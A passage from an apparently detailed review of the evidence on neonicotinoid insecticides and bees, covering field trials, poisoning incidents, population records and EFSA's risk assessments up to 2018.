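The control colonies were also contaminated. Their nectar contained up to 1.5 micrograms per kilogram of thiamethoxam, which was not one of the insecticides being tested. In nectar from the colonies beside the imidacloprid field, all imidacloprid readings were below 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, and the laboratory found no thiamethoxam. The control bees had therefore taken in more neonicotinoid than one of the groups that was supposed to be exposed.

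The Commission asked EFSA whether the trial changed its assessment of the three restricted substances. EFSA answered in its *Evaluation of the FERA study on bumble bees* (2013) that the trial could not support any conclusion about how neonicotinoids affect bumblebee colonies. Thompson's team had acknowledged the lack of replication and the contamination, and had called its results reassuring but not definitive. The disagreement was over whether such a trial could reassure anyone, and EFSA was right that it could not.

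Two years later, Dave Goulson of the University of Sussex drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Neonicotinoids impact bumblebee colony fitness in the field* (2015). He had a stake in the question, as one of the scientists behind Whitehorn's experiment. He asked whether colonies with more insecticide in their food did worse, rather than comparing the three fields.

Thompson's team had asked this too. Many residues were too low to detect, so the team filled the gaps with random values below the detection limit and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Colonies with more clothianidin in their nectar produced significantly fewer queens in every run. Thiamethoxam in pollen was significantly linked to queen production in 75% of the runs, but in none after the team removed two colonies with high residues. The Fera report's summary nevertheless stated that there was no clear, consistent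 relationship.

Goulson put the two colonies back into the analysis because they did not meet the usual statistical definition of outliers. He also replaced the random values, first with zero and then with the detection limit. This gave him 12 estimates of the link between residues and colony weight or queen production. In all 12, higher residues were associated with lower weight or fewer queens, and six of the estimates were statistically significant.

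Goulson was right that the original summary understated the evidence, but he went too far in calling harm to wild bumblebees the "inescapable conclusion". His analysis relied on a single food sample per colony. At two of the three sites, even the highest clothianidin reading in nectar was below the level the laboratory could measure reliably. The residues were also not assigned at random. A colony near plenty of wildflowers might collect nectar with lower residues and also raise more queens because it was better fed. EFSA had already warned that linking colony performance to one neonicotinoid meant little when the colonies were exposed to several. That objection applies to Goulson's analysis as much as to Fera's.

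### Sweden: harm to wild bees but not to honeybees

Maj Rundlöf of Lund University and colleagues published a much better trial in *Nature* in 2015. They used eight pairs of spring-sown oilseed rape fields in southern Sweden, matched by their surroundings. One field in each pair was sown with clothianidin-treated seed. Swedish public bodies and foundations funded the work.

Bumblebee colonies beside the treated fields produced 41% fewer males and 71% fewer queens, according to *Investigating the impacts of field‐realistic exposure to a neonicotinoid pesticide*. Solitary bees nested beside untreated fields but not beside treated ones. The drop in queens is close to Whitehorn's 85%. These bees foraged freely throughout, so the objection that researchers had forced bees to eat contaminated food did not apply to this result.

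The honeybees at the same fields showed no detectable harm. *Clothianidin seed-treatment has no detectable negative impact on honeybee colonies* (2019) reports that the team placed six colonies at each field, 96 in all, and repeated the test in 2014 with 40 colonies at ten fields. Colonies from treated fields went to treated fields again, so some were exposed for two seasons. Woodcock's team calculated from this trial that eight fields per arm are enough to detect a 20% loss of colony size but not a 15% loss. The Swedish result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on honeybees, and much better evidence than the manufacturers' trials.

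Finding both results in the same fields also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Large honeybee colonies can replace lost workers, so a honeybee trial is a poor guide to harm in other bees.

The main criticism came from scientists who had run a large German trial of clothianidin on bumblebees and found no harm. In *Large-scale monitoring of effects of clothianidin-dressed OSR seeds on pollinating insects*, they objected that the Swedish bumblebee colonies were uneven at the start and that the trial ended when the first new queens emerged. Uneven colonies mostly add noise, which tends to hide an effect rather than create one. The timing is a more serious problem because a colony that is late in producing queens can look like one that has failed. But slower growth would also be an effect of the insecticide, even if the 71% figure exaggerated the final loss of queens.

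### Three countries, three different results

The manufacturers found the largest of these trials the hardest to accept. Bayer and Syngenta paid the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, a British public research institute, to test honeybees in Germany, Hungary and the UK. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council funded the work on wild bees, and an independent committee scrutinised the design, monitoring and analysis, according to the National Honey Monitoring Scheme's *First pan-European field study shows neonicotinoid pesticides harm honeybees and wild bees*.

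Woodcock, Bullock and colleagues (2017), in *Country-specific effects of neonicotinoid pesticides on honey bees and wild bees*, used 33 sites averaging 63 hectares of winter-sown oilseed rape, far larger than the two-hectare fields in the manufacturers' earlier trials. They grouped the sites in threes and randomly assigned one site in each group to clothianidin, one to thiamethoxam and one to no neonicotinoid. Each treatment therefore had 11 sites, but only four each in Hungary and the UK and three in Germany.

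The honeybee results differed by country:

- In Hungary, colonies from the clothianidin sites had 24% fewer workers after the winter than the controls. Thiamethoxam had no significant effect.
- In the UK, so many colonies died that the team could not test the winter results statistically. Typical colonies were dead at all four clothianidin sites, but also at two of the four control sites.
- In Germany, the treatments had no detectable effect after the winter, and during flowering some measures were better at treated sites.

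The team suggested that the German colonies did better because they were healthier and fed less on oilseed rape. TheScienceBreaker's *when and where neonicotinoids are bad for bees*, a later summary for general readers, lists plentiful wildflowers and better disease control as possible ways to reduce the harm. The team's explanation is plausible, but three countries are too few to test it, since they also differ in climate, farming and much else.

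For wild bees, the seed treatments had no direct effect on the number of bumblebee queens or on solitary bee reproduction. But both were lower where the nests contained more neonicotinoid residue. The residue included imidacloprid, which nobody had applied in the trial and probably remained in the environment from earlier use. Residues explained 13.5% of the variation in bumblebee queens but less than 1% of the variation in solitary bee reproduction. As in Goulson's analysis, the bees were not randomly assigned to high or low residues, so other features of the sites could account for part of the link.

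The imidacloprid is an example of background contamination, a problem common to these trials. Cutler's, Thompson's and Woodcock's teams all found neonicotinoids where they had not applied them, and in the three-country trial residues in the nests were no higher at treated sites than at control sites. When the control bees are also exposed, the comparison measures only the effect of any additional exposure and tends to underestimate the total harm. By the time researchers ran large trials, neonicotinoids were so widespread that unexposed control sites were hard to find.

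### How the sponsors disputed the results

Bayer and Syngenta rejected the conclusion that the trial had shown harm to bees. By their count, 238 of the study's 258 comparisons showed no effect, nine showed harm and seven showed a benefit, while four had too few data. They argued that the scientists had drawn a general conclusion from a handful of results and that the differences between countries pointed to local conditions.

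The sponsors had a point, because the number of significant results is not in itself evidence of harm. At the usual 5% threshold, 254 tests of a harmless insecticide would produce about 13 significant results by chance, some suggesting harm and others benefit, and the trial produced 16. This check is rough because the team measured the same colonies in several ways, so the comparisons overlap.

The scientists argued in their defence that some measures matter more than others. Woodcock and colleagues emphasised the production of bumblebee queens and the number of honeybee workers after winter, which determines whether a colony persists from year to year. A lasting loss in one of these matters more than a dozen brief changes in stored pollen. The Hungarian result therefore deserves more attention, but it is no less likely to be a false alarm. It also probably exaggerates the true effect, because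 there were only four sites per treatment, and a small trial detects a loss most easily when chance makes the loss look bigger.

The paper was worded more carefully than the headline of the press release. It stated that neonicotinoids can reduce bees' ability to establish new populations and that the effects vary across countries, which is about as much as the data support. In their tally, the sponsors counted every non-significant comparison as a finding of no effect, the same mistake the statisticians had identified in Syngenta's French trial.

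### Canada: how long the exposure lasts

*Science* published another study in the same issue, a publicly funded one by Nadejda Tsvetkov of York University in Toronto and her colleagues. They first monitored honeybee colonies at 11 sites in Ontario and Quebec, five close to maize fields and six further away. Colonies near maize were exposed to neonicotinoids for up to four months, most of the active season. Much of the contaminated pollen came from plants other than maize, which suggests that the insecticides had spread beyond the crop.

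The team then fed clothianidin to colonies in amounts based on these measurements. Exposed workers' lives were 23% shorter, and their colonies were more likely to lose their queen. In separate laboratory tests, a common fungicide roughly doubled the acute toxicity of neonicotinoids to honeybees.

The evidence of harm therefore came mainly from a feeding experiment, which shares the limits of the dosing studies, and colonies near maize may differ from distant ones in other ways. If colonies in some farming regions encounter neonicotinoids for four months, Syngenta's French trial and Cutler's 2014 trial both tested a much shorter exposure than those colonies experience. Colonies spent at most 23 days a year beside the treated crop in Syngenta's trial and 14 days in Cutler's.

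### Whether the funder made a difference

The table lists the trials by year of publication. It counts fields or sites rather than hives.

| Trial | Funder | Crop and sites | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2007 | Bayer | Canola: 4 treated, 4 untreated | No harm detected in honeybees | Bees crossed between fields |
| France, 2013 | Syngenta | Rape: 2 treated, 2 untreated; maize: 3 treated, 3 untreated | No harm observed in honeybees | Too few fields for a useful statistical test |
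| England, 2013 | British government | Rape: 2 treated, 1 untreated | Disputed for bumblebees | Contaminated control, one field per treatment |
| Canada, 2014 | Bayer | Canola: 5 treated, 5 untreated | No harm detected in honeybees | Few fields, some contaminated control pollen |
| Sweden, 2015 | Public bodies and foundations | Rape: 8 treated, 8 untreated | Harm to wild bees, none detected in honeybees | Uneven bumblebee colonies, early end |
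| Germany, Hungary and UK, 2017 | Bayer and Syngenta; public funds for wild bees | Rape: 22 treated, 11 untreated | Honeybee results differ by country; wild bees do worse with more residue | Few sites per country, many comparisons |
| Canada, 2017 | Public funds | Maize: 5 sites nearby, 6 further away | Harm to honeybees | Harm shown mainly by feeding |

The three trials funded by manufacturers alone found no harm, while most of the others did. But those three tested only honeybees, and the publicly funded Swedish trial also detected no harm to honeybees, so differences in the species tested could explain much of the pattern. Bayer and Syngenta paid for most of the largest trial, and the British government paid for the one with the fewest fields, so company-funded trials were not always small.

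There is little evidence that the funders distorted the trial designs to hide harm, though they were closely involved in them. Bayer funded the 2014 Canadian trial and treated the seed, and its staff advised on the trial, as did Canadian and American regulators. The company also retested the leftover pollen with a more sensitive method and found clothianidin at three of the five control fields, which weakened the trial. Syngenta's French trial followed the official guideline of the time, which accepted trials without proper replication. This suited a manufacturer that wanted to show no effect, but regulators could have demanded more.

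The trials differed more in how they were analysed. Syngenta's scientists helped to analyse the French trial and judged the colonies to be similar without defining how large a difference would matter. The company later gave its critics the raw data, which allowed them to expose this weakness. Scientists at a public institute analysed the three-country trial under independent scrutiny and published conclusions that their sponsors disliked.

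The funders' interests are easiest to see in how the trials were interpreted. In January 2017, before the three-country trial's results were out, Campbell and colleagues at Syngenta praised it for having enough replication to allow a more meaningful analysis. After the results appeared, the company disputed what they meant. It had also called the risk low based on five pairs of fields in France, although its own scientists thought the data too sparse to analyse. But company funding is not the only reason that scientists read too much into weak data. Thompson's government scientists found reassurance in a trial with no usable control, and Goulson found proof of harm in the same trial.

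Comparing published trials also cannot show whether companies withheld unfavourable ones. Syngenta published the French results only in 2013, more than three years after the fieldwork ended, in response to calls for openness. Campaigners later obtained other company trials that the manufacturers had not published.

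## Poisoning incidents, residue surveys and long-term bee records

Field trials follow bees at a few dozen sites at most, usually for one or two seasons. Evidence from ordinary farming covers far more bees over many more years, but nobody randomly assigns which bees are exposed to the insecticide, so cause and effect are usually hard to establish. The main exception is an accident in Germany in 2008.

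### The Upper Rhine valley in spring 2008

That spring, farmers in the Upper Rhine valley sowed seed coated with Bayer's Poncho Pro to try to eradicate the western corn rootworm, a maize pest. The coating put 125 grams of clothianidin on each hectare, two and a half times the normal German rate. In late April, beekeepers began to find bees cramping, disoriented and dying, thousands a day at some hives.

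Farmers had used the product at this rate on smaller areas in 2006 and 2007, and nobody had reported any poisoning. In 2008 several things went wrong at once. On some batches, the coating stuck badly and rubbed off as dust. Pistorius, Bischoff and colleagues (2009), in *Bee poisoning incidents in Germany in spring 2008*, examined 82 lots of seed and found between 2 and about 60 grams of dust in the seed needed to sow one hectare. Clothianidin made up 28% of the fine dust from seed treated at the high rate. One gram of that dust therefore contained about 280 million nanograms of clothianidin, and a few nanograms can kill a bee.

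Most farmers used pneumatic machines, which hold each seed by suction and blow the exhaust air upwards or sideways. The weather was dry and windy, and oilseed rape and fruit trees were in flower during sowing. A state laboratory measured about 100 micrograms of clothianidin per kilogram on rape flowers one metre from a sown field.

More than 11,500 colonies showed symptoms. Inspectors estimated the damage at between one third and two thirds in 57% of affected colonies and higher in 18%, but few colonies died. Most recovered after the contaminated flowers faded, and beekeepers reported no unusual losses the following winter.

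Pistorius's team, at the federal Julius Kühn Institute, found clothianidin in 71 of 77 bee samples, or 92%. Press reports, such as the one in Common Dreams (2008), put the share of tested bees with clothianidin at 99%. That figure may be a garbled version of an early result, reported in the Deutscher Imkerbund's *Mit Clothianidin gebeiztes Saatgut ist Ursache für aktuelle Bienenschäden in Baden-Württemberg* (2008), that 29 of the first 30 samples tested positive for a contact poison. The federal authority suspended the clothianidin seed treatments for maize and rape on 15 May, about three weeks after the first reports.

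### Why investigators could identify the cause

Residues in dead bees are stronger evidence of poisoning when healthy bees rarely carry them, and clothianidin had been rare in German hives. A national monitoring project found none in 215 samples of bee bread, the pollen that colonies store, between 2005 and 2007. In 2008, Pistorius's team found it in 11 of 20 samples from damaged colonies. When the team checked for disease, it found that bees with and without the gut parasite Nosema were equally affected, and another laboratory found no viral infections. Eight further samples from the region pointed to sprays of other insecticides, so the investigators could tell one poisoning from another.

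In *An effective risk management approach to prevent bee damage*, Nikolakis, Chapple and colleagues (2009) also identified a comparison group of 33 municipalities in the valley where farmers had sown plenty of treated seed and nobody had reported damage. Reports of damage were concentrated where farmers had bought seed varieties whose batches shed a lot of dust in laboratory tests. In a few places, farmers had sown dusty batches with mechanical seeders, which emit little dust, and the bees nearby were unharmed.

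Researchers later reproduced the effect by spreading dust from treated maize seed in the field, at 0.25 to 1 gram of clothianidin per hectare. Bee deaths rose to between 4.3 and 17 times the earlier level, according to *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides*. Together with the match in time and place, the residues and the lack of disease, this experiment leaves little room for another explanation.

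Nikolakis's team, who worked for Bayer, concluded that faulty batches had caused the damage, rather than treated seed in general. Their maps support this for the Rhine valley. But *Effects of neonicotinoids and fipronil on non-target invertebrates* lists similar mass deaths in five other countries, and reports that the dust remained acutely toxic after manufacturers improved the coatings and machines. Italy suspended neonicotinoid seed treatments on maize in September 2008. The following spring, researchers monitored 60 hives in one region and saw no deaths at sowing time.

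Regulators had missed the danger partly because earlier dust trials seem to have used only clean seed. Italian scientists had already found imidacloprid on plants beside newly sown maize fields, in work published in 2003 and 2006.

The accident shows that dust can kill bees, but it provides little evidence about the effects of the small doses in nectar and pollen that most of the European dispute concerned. Bayer sampled pollen from 50 treated maize fields in the valley that summer and found an average of 3.4 micrograms of clothianidin per kilogram. Hives at three of the sites developed normally, but the company's paper reports no comparison hives away from treated maize.

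Incident records are also biased towards sudden deaths. In Canada in 2012, the more serious incidents linked to neonicotinoids involved 402 colonies, while those linked to older insecticides involved 3,855, according to *Review of field and monitoring studies*, which a Bayer scientist co-wrote. The comparison is fair evidence about acute poisoning. But beekeepers report piles of dead bees outside the hive, so a forager that gets lost and dies away from the hive is not counted.

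### The French sunflower dispute

French beekeepers faced that problem from 1994, when farmers first sowed sunflower seed treated with Gaucho, Bayer's brand of imidacloprid (Maxim, Widschut and van der Sluijs, 2014). Maxim and van der Sluijs report in *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees* that many bees failed to return in summer, while others huddled on the ground or hovered, disoriented, in front of the hive. The missing bees left no bodies to test. *Selected neonicotinoids and associated risk for aquatic organisms* describes the symptoms as more typical of the Varroa mite and the viruses it carries.

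The government suspended the sunflower treatment in January 1999 as a precaution. It renewed the suspension in 2001, explaining that nothing new had emerged for or against the product, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. It extended the suspension again in January 2003, acknowledging that no decisive scientific evidence had appeared since 1999.

Meanwhile, a committee of independent experts was reviewing the existing studies. In its 2003 report, it compared the imidacloprid a bee would probably take in with a level it considered safe:

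risk ratio = predicted exposure ÷ predicted no-effect level

A ratio above 1 is a warning that bees are taking in more than the no-effect level, which assessors normally set by dividing a dose from toxicity tests by a safety factor. If tests find harm at 1 nanogram a day and the safety factor is ten, for example, the no-effect level is 0.1 nanograms a day. A bee that takes in 0.3 nanograms a day then has a ratio of 3, although its dose is less than a third of the one that caused harm. A ratio above 1 therefore means that bees no longer have the full safety margin, which is a weaker finding than evidence that they are dying.

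According to *Evaluierung der Risiken*, a German translation of part of the committee's report, the committee calculated ratios for different groups of bees, such as larvae that eat pollen. The deputy Alain Moyne-Bressand wrote in *Question écrite n° 26847* that the committee had concluded that treated sunflower seed posed a "significant risk" to bees of several ages, and that the ratio for young workers eating maize pollen was also worrying. France suspended the maize treatment in 2004.

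This was a good reason for caution, but it did not establish what had caused the beekeepers' losses. The agriculture ministry noted that the sunflower suspension had brought no visible improvement and that bees had also died where farmers had not used Gaucho or Regent, another insecticide. Those deaths show that there were other causes in some places. The lack of improvement is weaker evidence, because farmers were still sowing treated maize at the time. There was also no reliable baseline. *Expert explanations of honeybee losses in areas of extensive agriculture in France* (2010) traces much of the disagreement to the lack of a shared way to define and measure the symptoms.

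### Mites, disease, flowers and weather

Honeybee colonies die for many reasons. Varroa mites weaken bees and spread viruses, cold springs keep foragers indoors, and intensive farming removes the wildflowers they feed on. These causes confound a study when they vary with exposure to the insecticide, as the supply of wildflowers may have in Goulson's analysis of the British bumblebee trial.

The German monitoring project is the best evidence that mites cause colony losses. Over four years, it followed about 1,200 colonies in 120 apiaries and recorded average winter losses of 7.9% to 15.9%. Colonies were more likely to die if they had many mites, either of two viruses, an old queen or few bees in autumn. The researchers found no link between winter losses and pesticide residues in bee bread.

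The project could hardly test the effects of neonicotinoids, although this result is often taken to clear them. Imidacloprid turned up in one of the 215 samples and clothianidin in none, so there were almost no colonies with known exposure to compare with the rest. German farmers also treated nearly all their rape seed, which left almost no untreated rape for comparison. The results do suggest that stored pollen rarely contained neonicotinoids at levels the laboratory could detect.

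Finding mites in a dead colony does not rule out an insecticide either. Some experiments suggest that neonicotinoids weaken bees' immune systems, in which case the insecticide might contribute to a death that looks like disease.

### Looking for an effect in national records

In *Evidence for pollinator cost and farming benefits of neonicotinoid seed coatings*, Budge, Garthwaite and colleagues (2015) tried to separate these causes statistically. They compared 126,220 inspections of honeybee colonies in England and Wales between 2000 and 2010 with pesticide use on oilseed rape. Inspectors had found 8.5% of the colonies dead. After allowing for region, weather and the area of rape, the team found higher losses where farmers used more imidacloprid (p = 0.004). The model predicted a 10% difference in colony mortality between low and high use.

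The study had less statistical power than its number of inspections suggests, because the team had to group the data by region and by every second year, which left 52 data points. The team first tested the combined use of the three restricted substances and found no link (p = 0.41). It then tested imidacloprid alone, because the other two came into wide use on oilseed rape only in 2010, but a second test raises the chance of a false positive. The model did not include a measure of mites.

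*Impacts of neonicotinoid use on long-term population changes in wild bees* (Woodcock, Isaac and colleagues, 2016) handled confounders better. It used 31,818 surveys of 62 species in England from 1994 to 2011, mostly by skilled volunteers. The records cover the years before and after 2002, when English farmers began using neonicotinoid seed treatments widely on rape. A species that volunteers did not record may have disappeared or been missed, and the model estimated how likely each was.

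The team then compared 34 species known to feed on oilseed rape with 28 not known to do so. Bad weather or a general loss of habitat should affect both groups, while insecticide in rape flowers should mainly affect the species that feed on them. Both groups were more likely to disappear from places with more treated rape, but the estimated effect was about three times as large for the species that feed on it (−1.37 against −0.46 on the model's scale). Even if a hidden factor caused the whole effect in the other group and affected both groups equally, about two thirds of the effect on the rape-feeding species would remain. Rape itself seemed to benefit these species, which makes it less likely that the crop caused the losses.

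This is the most persuasive of the correlational studies, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Bees that feed on rape probably live closer to arable fields and so are more exposed to other changes in farming. The team allowed for sprayed insecticides, but its model had no separate measure of lost hedges or meadows. The estimated losses were mostly modest. Since 2002, neonicotinoids accounted for the loss of more than 20% of occupied grid squares for five species, and more than 10% for 24. The records show only where a species occurs, so they can't show whether a surviving population is shrinking.

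Hallmann, Foppen and colleagues (2014), in *Declines in insectivorous birds are associated with high neonicotinoid concentrations*, looked further up the food chain. They compared trends in 15 Dutch farmland bird species from 2003 to 2010 with imidacloprid in nearby surface water. Fourteen species did worse where concentrations were higher, six of them significantly after a correction for testing many species. The average relationship was:

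yearly growth rate = 0.111 − 0.0374 × ln(imidacloprid in nanograms per litre)

The population growth rate falls to zero at about 19.4 nanograms per litre. Above that concentration, populations declined by 3.5% a year on average, which would remove 30% of the birds in a decade. In a run of good years for birds, growth would reach zero at a higher concentration, so the 19.4 figure is not a toxic threshold.

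Hallmann's team tested two rival explanations. When it added changes in crops, greenhouses, fertiliser, towns and natural land to the model, the link with imidacloprid remained. It also checked whether the same places had already been losing birds before imidacloprid arrived in 1994, and found no significant link for 1984 to 1995 (p = 0.15). But in the plots with data for both periods, the later link was also fairly weak (p = 0.031). These two results are too close to support the team's claim that the pattern appeared only after imidacloprid was introduced.

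The land-use model also left out other pesticides, which may reach the same water from the same greenhouses and fields. A scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Neonicotinoids linked to decline in population of some birds* expected debate about missing confounders and whether the analysis had properly handled similarities between neighbouring sites. The proposed mechanism is plausible because all 15 species feed their young almost entirely on invertebrates, and earlier research had found fewer aquatic insects in contaminated Dutch waters. The team acknowledged that birds might instead be harmed by eating treated seed or contaminated insects.

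### Residues in honey

Residue surveys avoid the problem of confounding because they measure only exposure. *A worldwide survey of neonicotinoids in honey* (Mitchell, Mulhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested 198 honey samples from every continent except Antarctica for five neonicotinoids. It found at least one in 75% of the samples and two or more in 45%. The contaminated samples averaged 1.8 nanograms per gram, well below the EU limits for human food.

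The 75% figure depends partly on how sensitive the equipment is. Mitchell's team noted that a British survey found clothianidin in 16 of 22 samples, all at levels too low to detect with the method used in a Serbian survey, which found none. The team's finding that 48% of its own samples exceeded 0.1 nanograms per gram is more informative, because that was the lowest concentration at which it knew of marked harm to insects other than pests. But that threshold comes from the most sensitive result in the literature, and the team added up the concentrations of substances that differ greatly in toxicity. In Europe, thiacloprid made up the largest share, and it is less toxic to bees than the three restricted substances.

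Even so, the survey makes it harder to dismiss doses like the low one in Whitehorn's bumblebee study as unrealistic. The survey's average was 1.8 micrograms per kilogram, compared with 0.7 in the sugar water those bumblebees were fed. The comparison is rough because bees concentrate nectar when they make honey and the average covers all five substances.

### What the records add to the experiments

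Whitehorn's and Rundlöf's experiments showed harm to bumblebees, but such experiments are easy to run only on the few species that breeders supply. Woodcock's records cover 62 species, many of which nobody has tested, over a period long enough for a population to disappear. The experiments make it more believable that the insecticide caused the losses in those records, and the records strengthen the case that the harm seen in experiments matters for wild populations.

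*Three years of banning neonicotinoid insecticides based on sub‐lethal effects* argues that neonicotinoids are unlikely to have caused bee declines, because the declines do not coincide with neonicotinoid use. This is a strong objection to treating the insecticides as the main cause of every decline, but a much weaker one to Woodcock's result, because an insecticide can speed up a decline that began for other reasons.

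The size of that contribution remains uncertain because farmers chose where to sow treated seed, and their districts already differed in pests, soils and wildlife. Bee and bird trends after the bans offer another test, though farmers changed which other insecticides they used at the same time.

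## How EFSA weighed the evidence, from 2012 to the present

The feeding experiments, field trials and bee records did not by themselves establish the risk from any particular use, such as clothianidin on sunflower seed, so EFSA had to assess it. Between 2012 and 2018 the Commission asked EFSA five times to review the evidence. EFSA compared the amount of insecticide a bee might take in with the amount known to harm it, rather than trying to establish whether neonicotinoids had caused bee populations to decline. Where the studies were too poor for this comparison, it recorded a data gap, meaning that an assessor lacked information needed to complete the risk assessment.

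### The 2012 statement

The Commission gave EFSA less than two months to decide whether the doses in Henry's and Whitehorn's experiments were realistic. EFSA collected details of more than 1,000 authorised uses and the residue measurements that national authorities held. It found that in some worst-case scenarios, a forager could take in more thiamethoxam in a day than Henry had given his bees. The same was true of clothianidin in a third experiment, by Christof Schneider and colleagues, in which half a nanogram reduced foraging. Schneider's imidacloprid doses, however, were higher than any intake EFSA could estimate from the residues. Whitehorn's concentrations were close to the highest found in Europe, but a bumblebee would have to feed only on treated crops for two weeks to match the exposure. EFSA wanted other researchers to repeat the experiments before anyone drew firm conclusions.

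The exercise also exposed gaps in the residue data. EFSA had none for sprays, which made up about 70% of the field uses, and for seed treatments it had data on five crops. In July 2012 the Commission told EFSA to start with seed treatments and granules of the three substances and leave the sprays for later.

### January 2013: high risk, low risk and no answer

EFSA announced its conclusions in January 2013. For exposure through nectar and pollen, it considered use acceptable only on crops that do not attract honeybees. For dust, it found a risk or could not exclude one, with exceptions such as sugar beet, glasshouse crops and some granules. For guttation, it could complete an assessment only for maize treated with thiamethoxam, where field studies showed an acute effect on honeybees.

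The detailed results were patchier than the announcement suggested. The table shows the results for clothianidin seed treatments, from EFSA's *Conclusion on the peer review of the pesticide risk assessment for bees* (2013).

| Crop | Acute risk to honeybees from dust | Risk to honeybees from nectar and pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Oilseed rape | High | High (acute) |
| Maize | High | Not completed |
| Cereals | High | Low |
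| Sugar beet | Low | Low |
| Sunflower, mustard, poppy, clover, alfalfa | Not completed | Not completed |

EFSA could not complete the risk assessment of any outdoor use for bumblebees and solitary bees. It also could not determine the risk from later crops that take up residues left in the soil.

There were so many gaps partly because the standard had changed. In May 2012, after the companies had run most of their studies, EFSA's pesticide panel proposed a much more thorough assessment of the risks to bees, with closer scrutiny of field trials. But many of the studies would have been weak by any standard. In three of them, colonies of 5,000 bees spent three or four days in tents of 16 square metres, where they could live off their stores. In a German trial, wasps carried off the dead bees before anyone counted them. A Canadian trial had no untreated field. EFSA rejected Cutler's 2007 trial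 partly because the treated and untreated plots were only 250 metres apart. EFSA therefore had no valid field study of clothianidin on oilseed rape.

EFSA and the national experts treated monitoring data with the same caution whether or not the data suggested harm. France had monitored hives near thiamethoxam-treated fields for three years and found no losses due to the treatment. Slovenia had reported poisoning in more than 2,500 hives in spring 2011. The experts thought both sets of data were of limited use for risk assessment, because too many other things vary between apiaries.

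The national experts also complained that some countries had cleaner seed coatings and better drilling machines than others, and that an assessment of every authorised use in the EU could not take these differences into account. EFSA agreed in principle but lacked the information to assess each country separately.

### One ratio, step by step

For nectar and pollen, EFSA's main tool was the exposure-to-toxicity ratio:

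exposure-to-toxicity ratio = insecticide a bee takes in per day ÷ LD50

This ratio is based on what the bee eats, whereas the hazard quotient is based on the grams applied per hectare. The following calculation is for a honeybee forager on oilseed rape treated with clothianidin at the highest authorised rate.

1. The highest residue in rape nectar, scaled to an application of one kilogram per hectare, was 0.2 milligrams per kilogram. Farmers could use up to 80 grams per hectare, so the expected residue is 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016 milligrams per kilogram, or 16 nanograms per gram of nectar.
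2. A forager needs up to 128 milligrams of sugar a day. If the nectar is 15% sugar, it must consume 128 ÷ 0.15 = 853 milligrams of nectar.
3. Its daily intake is therefore 0.853 × 16 = 13.65 nanograms.
4. The LD50 is 3.79 nanograms, so the ratio is 13.65 ÷ 3.79 = 3.6.

Taken literally, this ratio means that a forager swallows more than three times the dose that kills half of all bees, every day while the rape flowers. The Canadian and Swedish trials did not find the mass honeybee deaths that this would cause. The ratio is so high because EFSA chose the highest residue, the lowest sugar content in nectar and the forager with the highest energy needs. Honeybees prefer nectar with 30% to 50% sugar. At 40%, the ratio falls to 1.35, and for a forager with the lowest energy needs in EFSA's range it falls to 0.34.

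The calculation was not a mistake, because it is meant as a filter that clears the uses that look safe even under pessimistic assumptions and sends the rest on to field studies. For oilseed rape, there were no valid field studies, so the conclusion rested on the pessimistic estimate.

Ratios below 1 were also hard to interpret, because nobody had agreed how low a ratio had to be for the risk to count as low. EFSA would not call the risk low even for nurse bees eating maize pollen, whose ratio was at most 0.12. It had the same difficulty with sublethal effects. Dividing the 13.65 nanograms by Schneider's half a nanogram gives 27, but there was no agreed limit to compare that with.

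### The bee guidance and its 7% limit

In July 2013, after the Commission had adopted the restrictions, EFSA supplied the missing limits in its guidance on assessing pesticide risk to bees. The guidance starts from the goal that a honeybee colony at the edge of a treated field must not lose more than 7% of its strength, including over the winter, unless its exposure is among the highest 10% for such colonies. The same 7% limit applies to bumblebee colonies and populations of solitary bees.

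The 7% limit comes from a severity scale on which a loss below 7% counts as negligible, 7% to 15% as small, 15% to 35% as medium, and above 35% as large. The limit is therefore a judgement about which losses are too small to matter, and Woodcock's team reasonably asked EFSA to justify it.

From the protection goal, the guidance derives maximum ratios for the first stage of assessment:

| Bee | Acute (single dose) | Chronic (daily dose over ten days) |
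|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Bumblebee | 0.036 | 0.0048 |
| Solitary bee | 0.04 | 0.0054 |

These thresholds are all far below 1 because at a ratio of 1, half the bees die. A pesticide passes the chronic test for honeybees only if a bee's daily intake is less than 3% of the daily dose that kills half of a group in ten days.

Fera's *Changes to EFSA's guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products* recounts that the member states never fully endorsed the guidance. Some governments thought it was too conservative and required impractical field trials, and few agreed methods existed for testing bees other than honeybees. The Commission nevertheless told EFSA to apply the guidance to the three restricted substances, and the manufacturers later used this as an argument in court.

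### Sprays in 2015 and company data in 2016

EFSA returned to the sprays in 2015. Wherever it could complete the assessment, it either found a high risk or could not exclude one, according to the announcement reproduced in the Ontario Beekeepers' Association's *European Food Safety Authority confirms foliar use of neonicotinoids risk to bees*. These findings were less surprising than those for seed treatments, because spraying a crop in flower puts the insecticide directly where bees feed.

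The 2013 restrictions had also required the manufacturers to submit further studies by the end of 2014. Belgium evaluated the clothianidin studies, and EFSA then published its *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment for the active substance clothianidin* in October 2016. Some findings favoured the company. The assessors accepted that guttation mattered little in winter cereals, sugar beet and potatoes, and that flowering weeds posed a low risk where farmers used granules in maize, sorghum or potatoes.

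The problem was that clothianidin persists in soil, where the next crop can absorb it and carry it into its flowers. Some trials had measured this by mixing fresh clothianidin into the soil, others by sowing in fields where farmers had used it for years. The experts relied on the trials in previously treated fields, which was the more lenient choice because the insecticide there had aged and plants probably absorbed less of it. The highest residues were 1.5 micrograms per kilogram in maize pollen and 0.6 in phacelia nectar, which would give a honeybee forager about 0.32 nanograms a day.

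When EFSA repeated the calculation in 2018 with a slightly lower toxic dose of 0.95 nanograms a day, the chronic ratio was 0.34, or 11 times the limit. The trial soils contained 59 to 80 micrograms of clothianidin per kilogram, more than the 15 to 32 that EFSA predicted for ordinary use. But if uptake is proportional to the amount in the soil, dividing the ratio by the largest possible difference, a factor of about five, still leaves it at twice the limit. This mattered most for sugar beet, which farmers normally harvest before it flowers. It had looked like the safest outdoor use in 2013, but the flowers of the next crop could still expose bees.

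### How EFSA collected and graded the evidence for 2018

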